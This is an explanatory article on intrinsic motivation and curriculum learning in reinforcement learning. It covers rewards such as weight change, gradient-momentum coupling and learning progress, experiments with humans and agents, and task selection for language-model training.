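An agent can measure learning without probability distributions by tracking how much its model's parameters, or weights, change. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is sometimes equivalent to information gain. If the agent's belief about a weight follows a bell curve with a fixed variance σ², moving the weight from w to w′ gives an information gain of (w′ − w)²/(2σ²), so for a given σ, a larger change means more information.

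One study compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple world. At each step, the agent chose one of four numbers to observe, and a separate learner tried to predict the average value of each. One number never changed, two varied randomly around zero, and the fourth drifted slowly. The ideal agent would learn the constant number quickly, take longer to learn that the noisy ones average zero, and then spend most of its time observing the drifting one.

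Each learner has one weight, w, which is also its prediction. After an observation with error δ, it adds α·δ to the weight, where α is the step size. The weight-change reward is therefore

r_int = α·|δ|

With a fixed α, this reward is the absolute prediction error multiplied by a constant, so it has the same problem with noise. For α = 0.1, a noisy number keeps giving a reward of about 0.08, because the learner adjusts its weight after every random error. The drifting number gives only about 0.06 if the agent observes it at every step. In the experiment, the noisy numbers did distract agents with fixed step sizes.

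The researchers then let each learner adjust its own step size, α, using an existing algorithm called Autostep. If successive errors keep changing sign, the learner is probably adjusting to noise, and Autostep reduces α. If the errors tend to have the same sign, the learner is lagging behind, and α stays high or increases. With Autostep, the reward from the noisy numbers faded, and the agent concentrated on the drifting one.

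With Autostep, rewarding weight change gave the lowest average prediction error, 0.108, though two other rewards came close at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding squared error gave 0.292. A reward for the absolute change in average error, adapted from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's learning-progress measure, gave 0.124 and made the agent choose almost equally among the four numbers. This measure has trouble with the drifting number because a good learner's error there soon levels off, even though the learner has to keep changing its weight to follow the number.

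In a harder test with eight numbers, weight change did significantly better than every other reward and better than choosing at random. An approximate form of information gain did worse than random choice because it led the agent to spend almost all its time observing one number that occasionally jumped. Linke and colleagues attribute this to incorrect assumptions about how the numbers varied, so the result is weak evidence about exact information gain.

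They conclude that designers should improve the learner and keep the reward simple. If a learner can detect noise, it should stop updating in response, and the reward will then fade by itself. But Autostep also needs data to detect noise, and in the test with four numbers the agent spent longer on the noisy ones with Autostep than it did without Autostep under the best rewards. The study used no images or changing states and only one weight per prediction, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a large neural network, where one observation can change millions of weights.

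### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

Blad and colleagues designed Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC) for such networks. It rewards observations whose gradients act on parameters that have recently been moving in a consistent direction.

For each parameter i, the gradient gᵢ describes how strongly, and in which direction, the new observation pushes. The agent also keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum:

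mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ

The reward combines the two over all d parameters:

r_int = (1/√d)·Σᵢ |gᵢ·mᵢ/sᵢ|

The scale sᵢ prevents parameters with large gradients from dominating the sum. It is normally the running average of gᵢ², with a lower limit that depends on the size of the parameter. Because of the absolute value, an observation that pushes against the current direction also adds to the reward, since it still affects something the model is learning. The agent calculates the reward before adding the new gradient to the averages, so it never compares an observation with itself.

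Noise cancels out in the momentum because it has no consistent direction. Suppose one parameter always receives a gradient of +1, while another receives +1 or −1 at random. With β = 0.999, the first parameter's momentum approaches 1, while the second's typically stays within about 0.02 of zero. Both parameters have an average squared gradient of 1, so the first contributes about 1 to the sum and the second about 0.02.

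However, the television's own gradients don't cancel. If the network uses some of the same parameters for the television and the puzzle box, learning about the box creates momentum in those parameters, and the agent can also earn a reward from a picture of static whose gradients affect them.

The researchers first tested GMC on image classification, with 20 runs per method on each of two image collections. They divided ten types of image into groups of one, two, three and four, and the agent chose which group to train on. In the noise test, the program picked a new label at random from the group's types each time it showed an image, which made between 0% and 75% of the labels unpredictable, depending on the size of the group. Prediction error had drawn the agent to the noisiest images in this test, but GMC chose the four groups almost equally. After training, GMC slightly avoided the group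 without noise because both the gradients and the momentum had become small there.

A reward for the squared size of the gradient, without momentum, was less vulnerable to noise than prediction error but did worse than GMC. It resembles the weight-change reward but lacks the shrinking step size that reward depends on.

In a second test, each image received a random label once and kept it, so the network could in principle memorise them all. GMC favoured groups whose error was falling fastest, and the agent turned to the slower ones later. Prediction error produced almost the opposite order. But the network learned no faster with GMC than with random choice in either test. GMC also ranked the groups in the same order as a simple measure of change in error, so, as Blad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test their argument that parameters can reveal learning that doesn't show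 up in the error.

The benefit was clearer in MultiRoom, a family of mazes in which an agent opens doors and passes through a chain of rooms to a goal. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and earns a task reward only at the goal. When it turns, it often sees something it could not have predicted from its previous view. ICM's inverse model can identify a turn by comparing the two views, so the encoder keeps information about the layout. The forward model often cannot predict the layout that a turn will reveal, so its errors keep rewarding the agent for turning.

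Blad and colleagues kept ICM's networks and training but replaced its prediction-error reward with GMC. They ran each method 50 times in mazes of two, three, four and six rooms. In the smallest maze, ICM did slightly worse than PPO, the standard learning algorithm without curiosity. In the three larger mazes, ICM with GMC did better than ordinary ICM. With six rooms, ordinary ICM lost almost all its advantage over PPO, while ICM with GMC still solved the maze. Ordinary ICM also gave a larger share of its curiosity reward for turning, and its agents turned more and moved forward less.

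The two versions of ICM differed only in their reward, so this is good evidence that GMC can work better than prediction error when an agent keeps meeting things it can't predict. The researchers didn't test VIME or disagreement in the mazes. They also left out Learning Progress Monitoring because it needs a second network, so using it would have changed more than the reward.

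## When these rewards favour intermediate complexity

Rewards for learning are supposed to lead an agent to material of intermediate complexity, which it has not yet mastered but can currently learn. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) calls this an emergent property, because an agent that seeks learning progress avoids trivial and overly complicated situations without being told to. Whether this happens depends on the learning curves, which plot error or competence against practice, and on how they differ between activities.

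### When some activities take longer to learn

Suppose the agent's error on an activity after n trials is

e(n) = a + b·exp(−n/τ)

Here a is the error that remains however long the agent practises, such as 0.25 for television static. b is the error that practice can remove, and τ is the number of trials it takes to remove about 63% of it, so a large τ means that the activity is hard to learn. Learning progress is then

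LP(n) = (b/τ)·exp(−n/τ)

The unlearnable part, a, no longer appears. A small τ makes the error fall quickly at first, but progress runs out sooner. If the agent has spent n trials on each of several activities with the same b, setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero shows that progress is greatest where τ = n. The agent has already mastered activities with a much smaller τ and improves very slowly at those with a much larger τ.

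With b = 1, the progress per trial on three activities is:

| Trials on each activity | Easy (τ = 10) | Medium (τ = 100) | Hard (τ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | practically 0 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

The reward favours harder activities as the agent learns. Before any practice, it favours the easiest activity by a factor of ten. After 100 trials on each activity, it favours the medium one, and after 500 it favours the hardest by a factor of nine.

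A curious agent that always chose the activity with the most progress would spend about 23 trials on the easy one, until progress there had dropped to 0.01, the same as on the medium one. It would then give the medium activity about ten trials for every one on the easy activity, and start on the hard one after about 276 trials in total. From then on, the hard activity would take up nine trials in ten. This calculation assumes that the agent knows how much progress it would make on activities it hasn't tried, but a real agent has to try them now and then to find out. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (2014) describes the same order of practice, from easy skills to increasingly complex ones.

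### When only the remaining error differs

If all the activities have the same τ, the peak in the middle disappears. The reducible error that remains after n trials is b·exp(−n/τ), so the formula for progress becomes

LP = (remaining reducible error)/τ

Suppose an agent that seeks learning progress is learning three puzzle boxes, each with τ = 100, and has reducible errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 left on them. Its progress is 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 per trial, so it chooses the box it knows least about. An agent that seeks prediction error would choose the same box if none of the boxes is noisy. So if a person or a robot prefers the least familiar of several similar things, that preference is not evidence against learning progress as the motive.

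### When learning starts slowly

Exponential curves are steepest at the start, but many skills improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A common formula for such an S-shaped curve gives the probability of success after n trials as

p(n) = 1/(1 + exp(−(n − m)/s))

where m is the number of trials the agent needs to reach 50% success, and s is larger for more gradual curves. The slope of the curve, which is the agent's learning progress, is

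dp/dn = p(1 − p)/s

With s = 50, success rises by 0.0018 per trial when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, by 0.005 at 50%, and by 0.0018 at 90%. The agent now prefers activities at which it succeeds about half the time. This is true even if all the activities have the same curve and the agent has just practised some more than others.

The peak at 50% success assumes that s is the same for all activities. An activity with 90% success and s = 20 gives progress of 0.0045 per trial, more than the 0.0025 from one with 50% success and s = 100. S-shaped curves also bring back the plateau problem. At 1% success and s = 50, progress is only 0.0002 per trial, so the agent may abandon the activity too early.

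If a designer used p(1 − p) itself as the reward, without measuring the learning curve, an agent would earn the maximum of 0.25 forever by guessing the results of fair coin tosses, which would not happen with learning progress. This is because p(1 − p) is also the variance of an outcome that is either success or failure.

### Seeking errors and avoiding them

An agent that seeks prediction error does not prefer intermediate complexity. Its reward, a + b·exp(−n/τ), increases with both the noise and the difficulty of an activity. With no noise, the errors after 100 trials on each of the three activities in the table are about 0, 0.37 and 0.90, so the agent favours the hard one. The same is true after any equal amount of practice on each. If there is also a source of noise with a constant error of 0.7, the agent will switch to it after about 357 trials on the hard activity and stay there.

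An agent that tries to minimise its prediction errors has the opposite problem. It prefers the easy activity to the other two, but it would like a dark, silent room even more, because it can predict everything there. Critics have raised this objection to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, organisms perceive and act to minimise surprise, meaning here the improbability of their sensations. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

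Friston replies that how surprising something is depends on the agent's model. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations s alone, but the theory is about H(s|m), the average surprise given the agent's model m. If an animal's model predicts a rich and changing environment, the animal will find the dark room surprising and leave, while a species that evolved in caves will stay. Friston and colleagues have Clark worry that this makes the theory too accommodating, since it is compatible with a very large range of lifestyles and minds. The reply can explain why an animal leaves the room, but it doesn't imply that the animal will then seek intermediate complexity.

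Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that an agent has to explore if it wants to make fewer errors in the long run, even if it makes more of them for a while. In their version of the theory, the quantity that the agent minimises over future actions includes a term that favours information gain. The long-run argument isn't enough by itself, because if the room stayed perfectly predictable and the agent needed nothing from outside, its long-run error would already be zero. The agent would need another reason to leave, such as an expectation of being fed or the information-gain term. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the dark-room objection, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) answers him much as Friston did, by arguing that surprise is relative to a model.

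### Whether the knowledge will be useful

So far, every reduction in error has counted equally. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask what an agent should explore if some knowledge is more likely to be useful than other knowledge. They imagine an agent that will meet some of the things around it again and will earn a reward each time it responds correctly. If the agent has met something h times, its confidence, or probability of responding correctly, is

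c = 1 − exp(−h/τ)

The value of everything the agent knows is the sum of p·c over all the things it might meet, where p is now the probability of meeting each one again. The best thing to explore next is whatever increases this sum fastest, which gives

curiosity = (p/τ)·exp(−h/τ)

This is the earlier formula for learning progress, with b = 1, multiplied by the probability that the agent will need what it learns.

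Dubey and Griffiths then compare two kinds of environment. In one, past frequency doesn't predict future frequency, so p is the same for everything and the agent is most curious about whatever it has met least. In the other, common things stay common, so p is proportional to h and curiosity is proportional to (h/τ)·exp(−h/τ). Curiosity then peaks at h = τ, when confidence is 63%, because rare things are unlikely to come up again and the agent already knows the common ones.

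For example, suppose τ is 10 and the agent has met one fact 2 times, another 10 times and a third 50 times. Leaving out constant factors, its curiosity about them in the first environment is 0.82, 0.37 and 0.007, so it prefers the least familiar fact. In the second environment, its curiosity is 0.16, 0.37 and 0.03, so it prefers the one in the middle. All three facts are equally hard to learn, so the peak in the second environment comes entirely from the probability of needing them. Dubey and Griffiths illustrate the difference with a resident of San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, until she has to move to Kakamega for a job.

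Their theory differs from learning progress by the factor p. In the environment where p is constant, their formula ranks things exactly as learning progress does, and with equal τ both favour the least familiar. Yet they say learning progress predicts a preference for intermediate complexity, in contrast to theories based on novelty.

They also overgeneralise when they write that their qualitative predictions hold for any curve along which confidence keeps rising with exposure. If confidence follows an S-shaped curve and p is constant, curiosity peaks at intermediate confidence, and the preference for novelty disappears. Later in the paper they discuss 2006 work by Son and Sethi that implies this, and suggest that both the learning curve and the environment probably matter.

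### Two experiments with adults

Dubey and Griffiths tested the first prediction on 303 people recruited online. Participants rated their confidence and curiosity about 40 trivia questions. They then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting an extra ten seconds. Finally, they answered ten of the questions and earned $0.08 for each correct answer. Before deciding which answers to reveal, one group learned that the ten questions would mostly be ones they had felt confident about. The other group learned that the ten would be chosen at random.

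People in the first group were most likely to reveal answers they were moderately confident about. In the second group, people revealed fewer answers the more confident they were. The initial ratings, which participants gave before they knew how the final questions would be chosen, peaked at intermediate confidence in both groups. But the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2 between the fitted curve and the ratings.

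In a second experiment, 209 people could practise three games before playing one of them for a bonus of $0.25. In each game they had to discover the key presses that unlocked two boxes, with one key per box in the easy game, three in the medium game and six in the hard one. Each person first had a few guesses at every game and then divided 30 practice guesses among them as they liked. On average, they divided them like this:

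| Condition | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four guesses per game beforehand | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight guesses per game beforehand | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Four guesses beforehand, and an 80% chance of the hard game in the bonus round | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

People usually started with the easy game and moved on to harder ones. Extra experience shifted their practice towards the hard game, as the formula predicts, and so did a higher chance of needing that game. But in the second condition, people practised the hard game only slightly more than the medium one. The test that Dubey and Griffiths report compares all three games at once, so it doesn't establish that this difference is real. The easy game also had only two keys to find, which left little to practise.

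If p is constant, the prediction that people will favour the medium game also requires that they have already had some practice, as the participants had. According to Dubey and Griffiths, total curiosity over a period of practice is highest for things of medium difficulty in both environments. But counted from the first encounter, the total over H encounters is proportional to 1 − exp(−H/τ), which is always highest for the easiest thing.

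Both experiments paid people for what they learned. The participants' choices show that people consider how likely they are to need knowledge when money is at stake, but the experiments don't show whether people do the same when they are curious and nothing is at stake. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately define curiosity broadly enough to include both cases. They also acknowledge that they manipulated curiosity artificially and that in the second experiment they recorded how people played without asking how curious they were.

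### The layout of the environment

The layout of the environment matters as well as how often things recur. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds of rooms and corridors, most with 100 states. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, a "source" room with connections to many distant places, or a "stochastic" room where each action led to a random neighbouring state. The researchers judged each agent on how quickly it discovered all the states, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

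Across 135 variants of these worlds, agents that sought information gain generally did best at discovering states and building a model, while agents that sought novelty visited the states most evenly. But the ranking depended on the layout. In worlds with a sink room, novelty was also the best reward for discovering states, because information gain rewarded agents for trying every untested action, and many of these actions led back to the sink. In worlds with a source room, trying every action helped, because the agent had to return to that room repeatedly to learn where all its connections led.

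In another set of worlds, which always had a sink, the researchers changed only how much the paths branched. Novelty was among the best rewards when the other states formed a single line, but among the worst for discovery and model accuracy when they formed a tree. A novelty-seeking agent tends to follow a known route to a rarely visited state, so it can miss the side branches. Gruaz and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which found that novelty was the main drive behind human exploration, used an environment much like the single line. They suggest repeating that study in an environment with branches.

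Some agents sought surprise, measured by how improbable each outcome was under their model. After they had learned their way around, they spent much of their time in the stochastic room, as we would expect from the noisy-TV problem. Agents that sought information gain eventually acted at random, because they had nothing left to learn.

A reward that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best result on all three measures in every type of world. It also did well when measured by how long agents took to reach a hidden task reward, although they reached it fastest when information gain had three-quarters of the weight. All the agents had perfect memory and planned with their models, so the results may not hold for agents or people with more limited resources.

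The study didn't include learning progress or directly test a preference for intermediate complexity. Outside the stochastic rooms, each action always had the same result, and the agents needed about the same number of tries to learn each one. This is the case of equal τ, in which a reward for learning favours whatever the agent has tried least.

### What agents actually choose

Some agents prefer intermediate difficulty because their designers built in that preference. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a system in which one network learns to generate goals of intermediate difficulty for the agent, while another learns to tell them apart from other goals. We therefore can't tell from this agent's practice of moderately difficult goals whether learning progress would also have led it to them.

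Other publications derive the preference from a definition or from hypothetical curves. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) starts from the view that valuable patterns are neither random nor trivial, and infers that useful tasks should get harder as an agent becomes more capable. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) draws learning curves for five imaginary problems and makes the agent's preference for each problem proportional to the slope of its curve. Like the table at the start of this section, the drawing shows what should happen if real learning curves have the assumed shapes.

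Some evidence also comes from agents whose designers did not specify a level of difficulty. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot moved on from the toy's easy reaction to the harder one, and Gradient-Momentum Coupling led Blad and colleagues' agent first to the images whose error was falling fastest. The order isn't always so regular. In *CURIOUS* (2018), agents that chose what to practise by learning progress could learn to stack objects before, after or at the same time as they learned to pick them up and place them, depending partly on chance events early in training.

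Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, provide one of the more detailed measurements. They trained a small neural network to reproduce drawings of imaginary animals, each described by four numbers such as leg length and ear separation. For an input i and an output o, the size of the network's learning step is proportional to

(i − o)·o(1 − o)

The researchers let the network choose its next drawing by maximising the absolute value of (i − o) × o(1 − o), where i is the target value and o is the output. The first factor, i − o, is the error. The second, o(1 − o), is the slope of the output unit's S-shaped response, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. If i = 1, the product equals o(1 − o)², which is greatest at o = 1/3, where the error is about 0.67. The error is largest at o = 0, but the network would learn nothing there because the slope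 is zero.

This preference for fairly large but not maximal errors depends on Twomey and Westermann's choice to train the network to minimise squared error. With cross-entropy, another common measure of error, the factor o(1 − o) cancels out of the learning step at the output, and the same rule would choose the largest error. Learners trained differently therefore needn't show the preference.

In Twomey and Westermann's study, each of 24 networks put eight drawings in order. The researchers ranked all 40,320 possible orders by the average difference between successive drawings. This average had 281 distinct values, so the ranks ran from 1st, the most varied, to 281st. The networks' orders ranked 34th, 41st or 50th. The researchers call this intermediate complexity towards the high end, though all three ranks are in the top fifth.

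The individual choices were less moderate than the average. Every network began by moving to the drawing that differed most from its first one. In 18 of the 24 runs, the network then made the smallest jump available, a middling one, and the largest available, in that order. An intermediate average can come from a mixture of extreme choices, so a study that measures only the average can't show that a learner prefers moderately complex items.

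To measure what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on new drawings and calculated how much of the total error came from animals with extreme features. A high share suggests that the network had learned what a typical animal looks like. The median share was 0.97 for networks that maximised the full product, 0.91 for those that always chose the drawing most different from the current one, and 0.77 for those that chose the largest error. In an earlier experiment with fixed orders, the most varied orders gave 0.99 and random orders 0.83. Maximising the learning step therefore worked almost as well as the most varied orders, while seeking the largest error did worse than showing the drawings at random. All eight drawings were learnable and each network saw all of them, so the experiment couldn't test whether a network would avoid trivial or unlearnable material.

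## Choosing tasks and goals by learning progress

An agent with a list of tasks, each with its own reward, can learn each task from that task's reward and use learning progress only to choose what to practise next. It doesn't need a curiosity reward at every step. The agent then gets no reward for watching a television, unless that is one of its tasks. Progress here usually means a rise in competence, such as a higher success rate on a task, rather than a fall in prediction error.

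*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the progress on task m over the next n choices as

LP = P(m; πᵢ₊ₙ) − P(m; πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the agent's policy after i choices and P is its performance. If we add up the progress from every choice on every task, we get the total improvement over the whole of training, which is what a designer usually wants. But the agent can't know its future performance, so practical methods rely on recent improvement, as IAC does. The sum also includes tasks the agent isn't practising. Learning to walk may help an agent to run, and a method that measures progress only on the task it has just practised will miss this.

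### One update with three tasks

Researchers often treat the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide her coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best. Here each task is a machine, and the reward is learning progress. The rewards change as the agent learns, so recent results have to count for more than old ones.

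Suppose a robot can practise picking up a cup, stacking blocks or threading a needle, the last of which is impossible with its gripper. It stores the results of its last 20 attempts at each task and compares the newer ten with the older ten.

| Task | Successes in older ten | Successes in newer ten | Progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Blocks | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 67% |
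| Needle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

One full update works like this:

1. The progress values add up to 0.4, so the cup's share is 0.1/0.4 = 25%, the blocks' share is 75% and the needle's is zero.
2. The robot follows these shares 80% of the time and otherwise picks any task at random, in case a neglected one has become learnable. The chance for the blocks is therefore 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 67%.
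3. The robot draws the blocks, stacks them successfully and updates its policy from the task reward.
4. The new success joins the newer ten attempts. The oldest of those moves into the older ten, which drops its own oldest attempt. If both of these were failures, the counts are now 2 and 6, and progress on the blocks is 0.4.
5. The chances for the next draw become 23% for the cup, 71% for the blocks and 7% for the needle.

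Once the robot can stack blocks reliably, its success rate will be about the same in both halves of its record, so it will rarely choose the blocks. The cup's progress of 0.1 may well be luck, since a robot with a constant success rate of 95% will often have one more success in one set of ten attempts than in another.

### From robot goals to Minecraft

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot chose a movement and predicted what would happen. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013), the robot instead chose an outcome as its goal and then looked for movements that would produce it. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) groups this work with methods that divide a continuous space of goals into regions and estimate progress from the goals the agent has practised. These methods work when a few numbers describe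 each goal, such as a target position for the robot's hand.

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), Graves, Bellemare and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to choose a network's training data. They tested rewards based on gains in prediction accuracy and on increases in the network's complexity. The simplest is prediction gain, the network's error on a sample before training on it minus its error on the same sample afterwards. According to *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019), prediction gain generally gave the best results. Linke and colleagues report that a complexity-based reward for making the network's weights smaller did worse than random choice.

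Prediction gain is the before-and-after comparison that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner had criticised, although averaging over many samples from a task makes it less sensitive to chance. Graves and colleagues also tried measures that test the network on fresh samples, so memorising a sample doesn't count as progress, but these require more computation.

The bandit also rescales each gain relative to past gains. Gains below the 20th percentile become −1, gains above the 80th become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly. If the two percentiles are 0.01 and 0.05, a gain of 0.04 becomes 0.5. As with normalised prediction errors, the reward therefore shows how a task compares with others, not whether the network is still learning much.

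Matiisen and colleagues, in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), separated the learner ("student") from the program that chooses its tasks ("teacher"). One of their tests used five *Minecraft* tasks, from reaching a target in a single room to crossing four rooms separated by lava and walls. A student that practised only the last task made no progress. In a comparison using three runs, the automatic teacher did about as well as a hand-written schedule that gave each task between 200,000 and 600,000 steps.

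*CURIOUS* applied absolute learning progress, which counts losses of competence as well as gains, to a simulated robot that learned several kinds of goals with a single policy. The robot moved on to more complex goals over time and went back to goals it was forgetting. It also coped with distracting goals and changes to its body. But the designers had to sort the goals into groups beforehand.

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, let the teacher find such groups itself. Their students were simulated walkers that had to cross tracks with obstacles called stumps, and the teacher chose the height and spacing of the stumps. Their method, ALP-GMM, works as follows:

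1. After the student attempts a track, the teacher finds the most similar earlier track and takes the absolute difference between the two rewards as the progress. If the rewards are 80 and 30, progress is 50.
2. At regular intervals, it fits between two and ten overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the 250 most recent tracks and their progress values.
3. It picks a cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's average progress and draws the next track from it. It chooses 20% of tracks at random.

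The researchers tested the students on 50 kinds of track. Walkers with short legs, for which most tracks were impossible, mastered 14.9% of the tracks with ALP-GMM, 10.6% with an earlier clustering method and 8.6% with a method that splits the space into boxes much as IAC does. All three clearly beat random selection, but the difference between the two clustering methods could be due to chance. A hand-made curriculum did best, with over 20%, because its designers knew which tracks were easy. For walkers with ordinary legs, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps but then fell back, and ALP-GMM finished ahead.

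*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest of these experiments, in which OpenAI trained an agent to obtain any of 107 *Minecraft* items on request. Many items require others first. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. For each item, the teacher kept a running average of the success rate, p_fast, and a slower average, p_slow, calculated by averaging p_fast again. Learning progress was |p_fast − p_slow|. If the agent has recently improved, so that p_fast is 0.40 and p_slow is 0.25, learning progress is 0.15.

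The teacher has to average success rates over a suitable length of time, because comparing two nearby moments mostly measures chance, while comparing distant ones misses recent changes.

With this curriculum, the agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5% of the time, compared with 17 for an agent that practised all items equally. Part of this gain came from a bonus that the better agent also received for obtaining items other than the one requested, as long as it couldn't yet obtain them reliably. Adding the bonus to equal practice raised the number of items above 17, and adding the curriculum raised it further. When the teacher counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot many items and had to relearn them. The researchers ran each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and they described the study as partial work without comparisons to other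 methods.

They also explain why they didn't select items with an intermediate success rate. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it does so 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20%, however well it learns the task. A teacher that selects tasks with success rates between 10% and 90% would keep choosing jungle planks, while one that selects tasks by learning progress would stop choosing them once the success rate levelled off.

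### A language model that predicts its own progress

A teacher can keep a separate record of the agent's progress on each of 107 items, but this is hard with millions of goals written in ordinary language. Testing the agent on every goal takes far longer than training it, while recording progress only on the goals it practises leaves most goals without a record. Grouping the goals solves both problems, but someone must already know which goals belong together.

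Gaven and colleagues' method, MAGELLAN, trains a language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal:

1. The predictor reads the goal and a description of the scene. A small network on top of the language model turns the model's internal representation into a probability of success, C(g).
2. After each attempt, the agent stores the goal and whether it succeeded. The predictor trains on the 5,000 most recent attempts, with more weight on the newest.
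3. The agent keeps the last 100 versions of the predictor and compares the newest with the oldest:

ALP(g) = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|

4. It chooses its next goal with a probability proportional to ALP(g). At first it chooses all its goals at random, but the random share gradually falls to 20%.

Like γ-Progress, MAGELLAN compares a model with an older version of itself, but its models predict the agent's success rather than the agent's next observation. The predictor can also generalise, so if the agent learns to grow carrots, the predictor may raise its estimate of the agent's success at growing tomatoes before the agent has tried. Storing 100 versions of the predictor is practical because only a small set of added weights changes.

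The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-based game. The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. In the game, the agent can pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores and feed the grown herbivores to young carnivores. Picking something up takes at least two actions and growing a carnivore takes ten. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when the scene has no water. Only about one goal in a thousand involved growing a carnivore.

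They compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals:

- Uniform sampling chose all goals equally often.
- Online-ALP kept a separate record of successes for each goal.
- EK-Online-ALP kept one record for each of five groups that the researchers defined, one of which contained all the impossible goals.

After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without ready-made groups whose success rate, averaged over eight runs, was at least 90% on every type of goal. EK-Online-ALP learned faster, mainly because of how it explored at random. Once random choices had fallen to 20% of attempts, MAGELLAN still spent about 16% of all its attempts on impossible goals chosen at random, compared with 4% for a method that picks one of five groups at random.

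The predictor also worked for goals the agent had never practised. On average, its estimate differed from the actual success rate by 0.11, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assumed a success rate of zero for any new goal. MAGELLAN was least accurate on new carnivore goals, with an error of 0.30, because it overestimated how well the agent would generalise. The researchers also tested what happened when they replaced all the goals during training. If the agent was already making progress on some type of goal, MAGELLAN adapted about as well as the method with ready-made groups. If it wasn't, the ready-made groups helped the agent find something learnable sooner.

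The predictor had learned some of the game's rules. Its internal representation grouped impossible goals by the missing object, for example by putting together goals that lacked water. The predictor needed to adapt this representation to do well. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the small network on top, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

Random exploration limits the method. In the full version of Little-Zoo, 92% of the roughly 20 million goals were impossible, and random choices found learnable goals too slowly for the available computing time. The researchers therefore used a smaller set in which more of the goals were possible. They advise against generalising from these experiments to open-ended learning in the real world.

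### Choosing problems for language models

Developers often train current language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, the model tries each problem several times, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for that group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

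This wastes a lot of computation. In one set of 2,560 problems in *AutoScaffold* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 575 problems and solved 156 every time, so 28.6% gave no learning signal. AutoScaffold keeps these problems and uses a "teacher" model to adjust how much of a hint comes with each one. Raising the hint level from 25 to 45 or 50 made 55–60% of the problems the model had always failed solvable at least sometimes.

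Other methods choose problems by their success rate. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) select problems with a high variance of success, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. They report higher final accuracy than with ordinary training, in as little as a third of the steps. This variance, which they call "learnability", is not the same as learning progress.

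Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, combine a similar measure with a bandit. Their method, SEC, sorts problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty, and repeats these steps:

1. It draws each problem's category with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the category's current score and τ controls how strongly high scores matter.
2. The model attempts the problems and learns from the results.
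3. The category's payout, r, is the average absolute advantage of the answers.
4. SEC updates the score to αr + (1 − α)Q, so that recent payouts count most.

When the model's reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward for choosing a problem is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues use it as an estimate, which takes little compute, of how much the model's weights will change. Like p(1 − p), it doesn't decline when the model can only guess.

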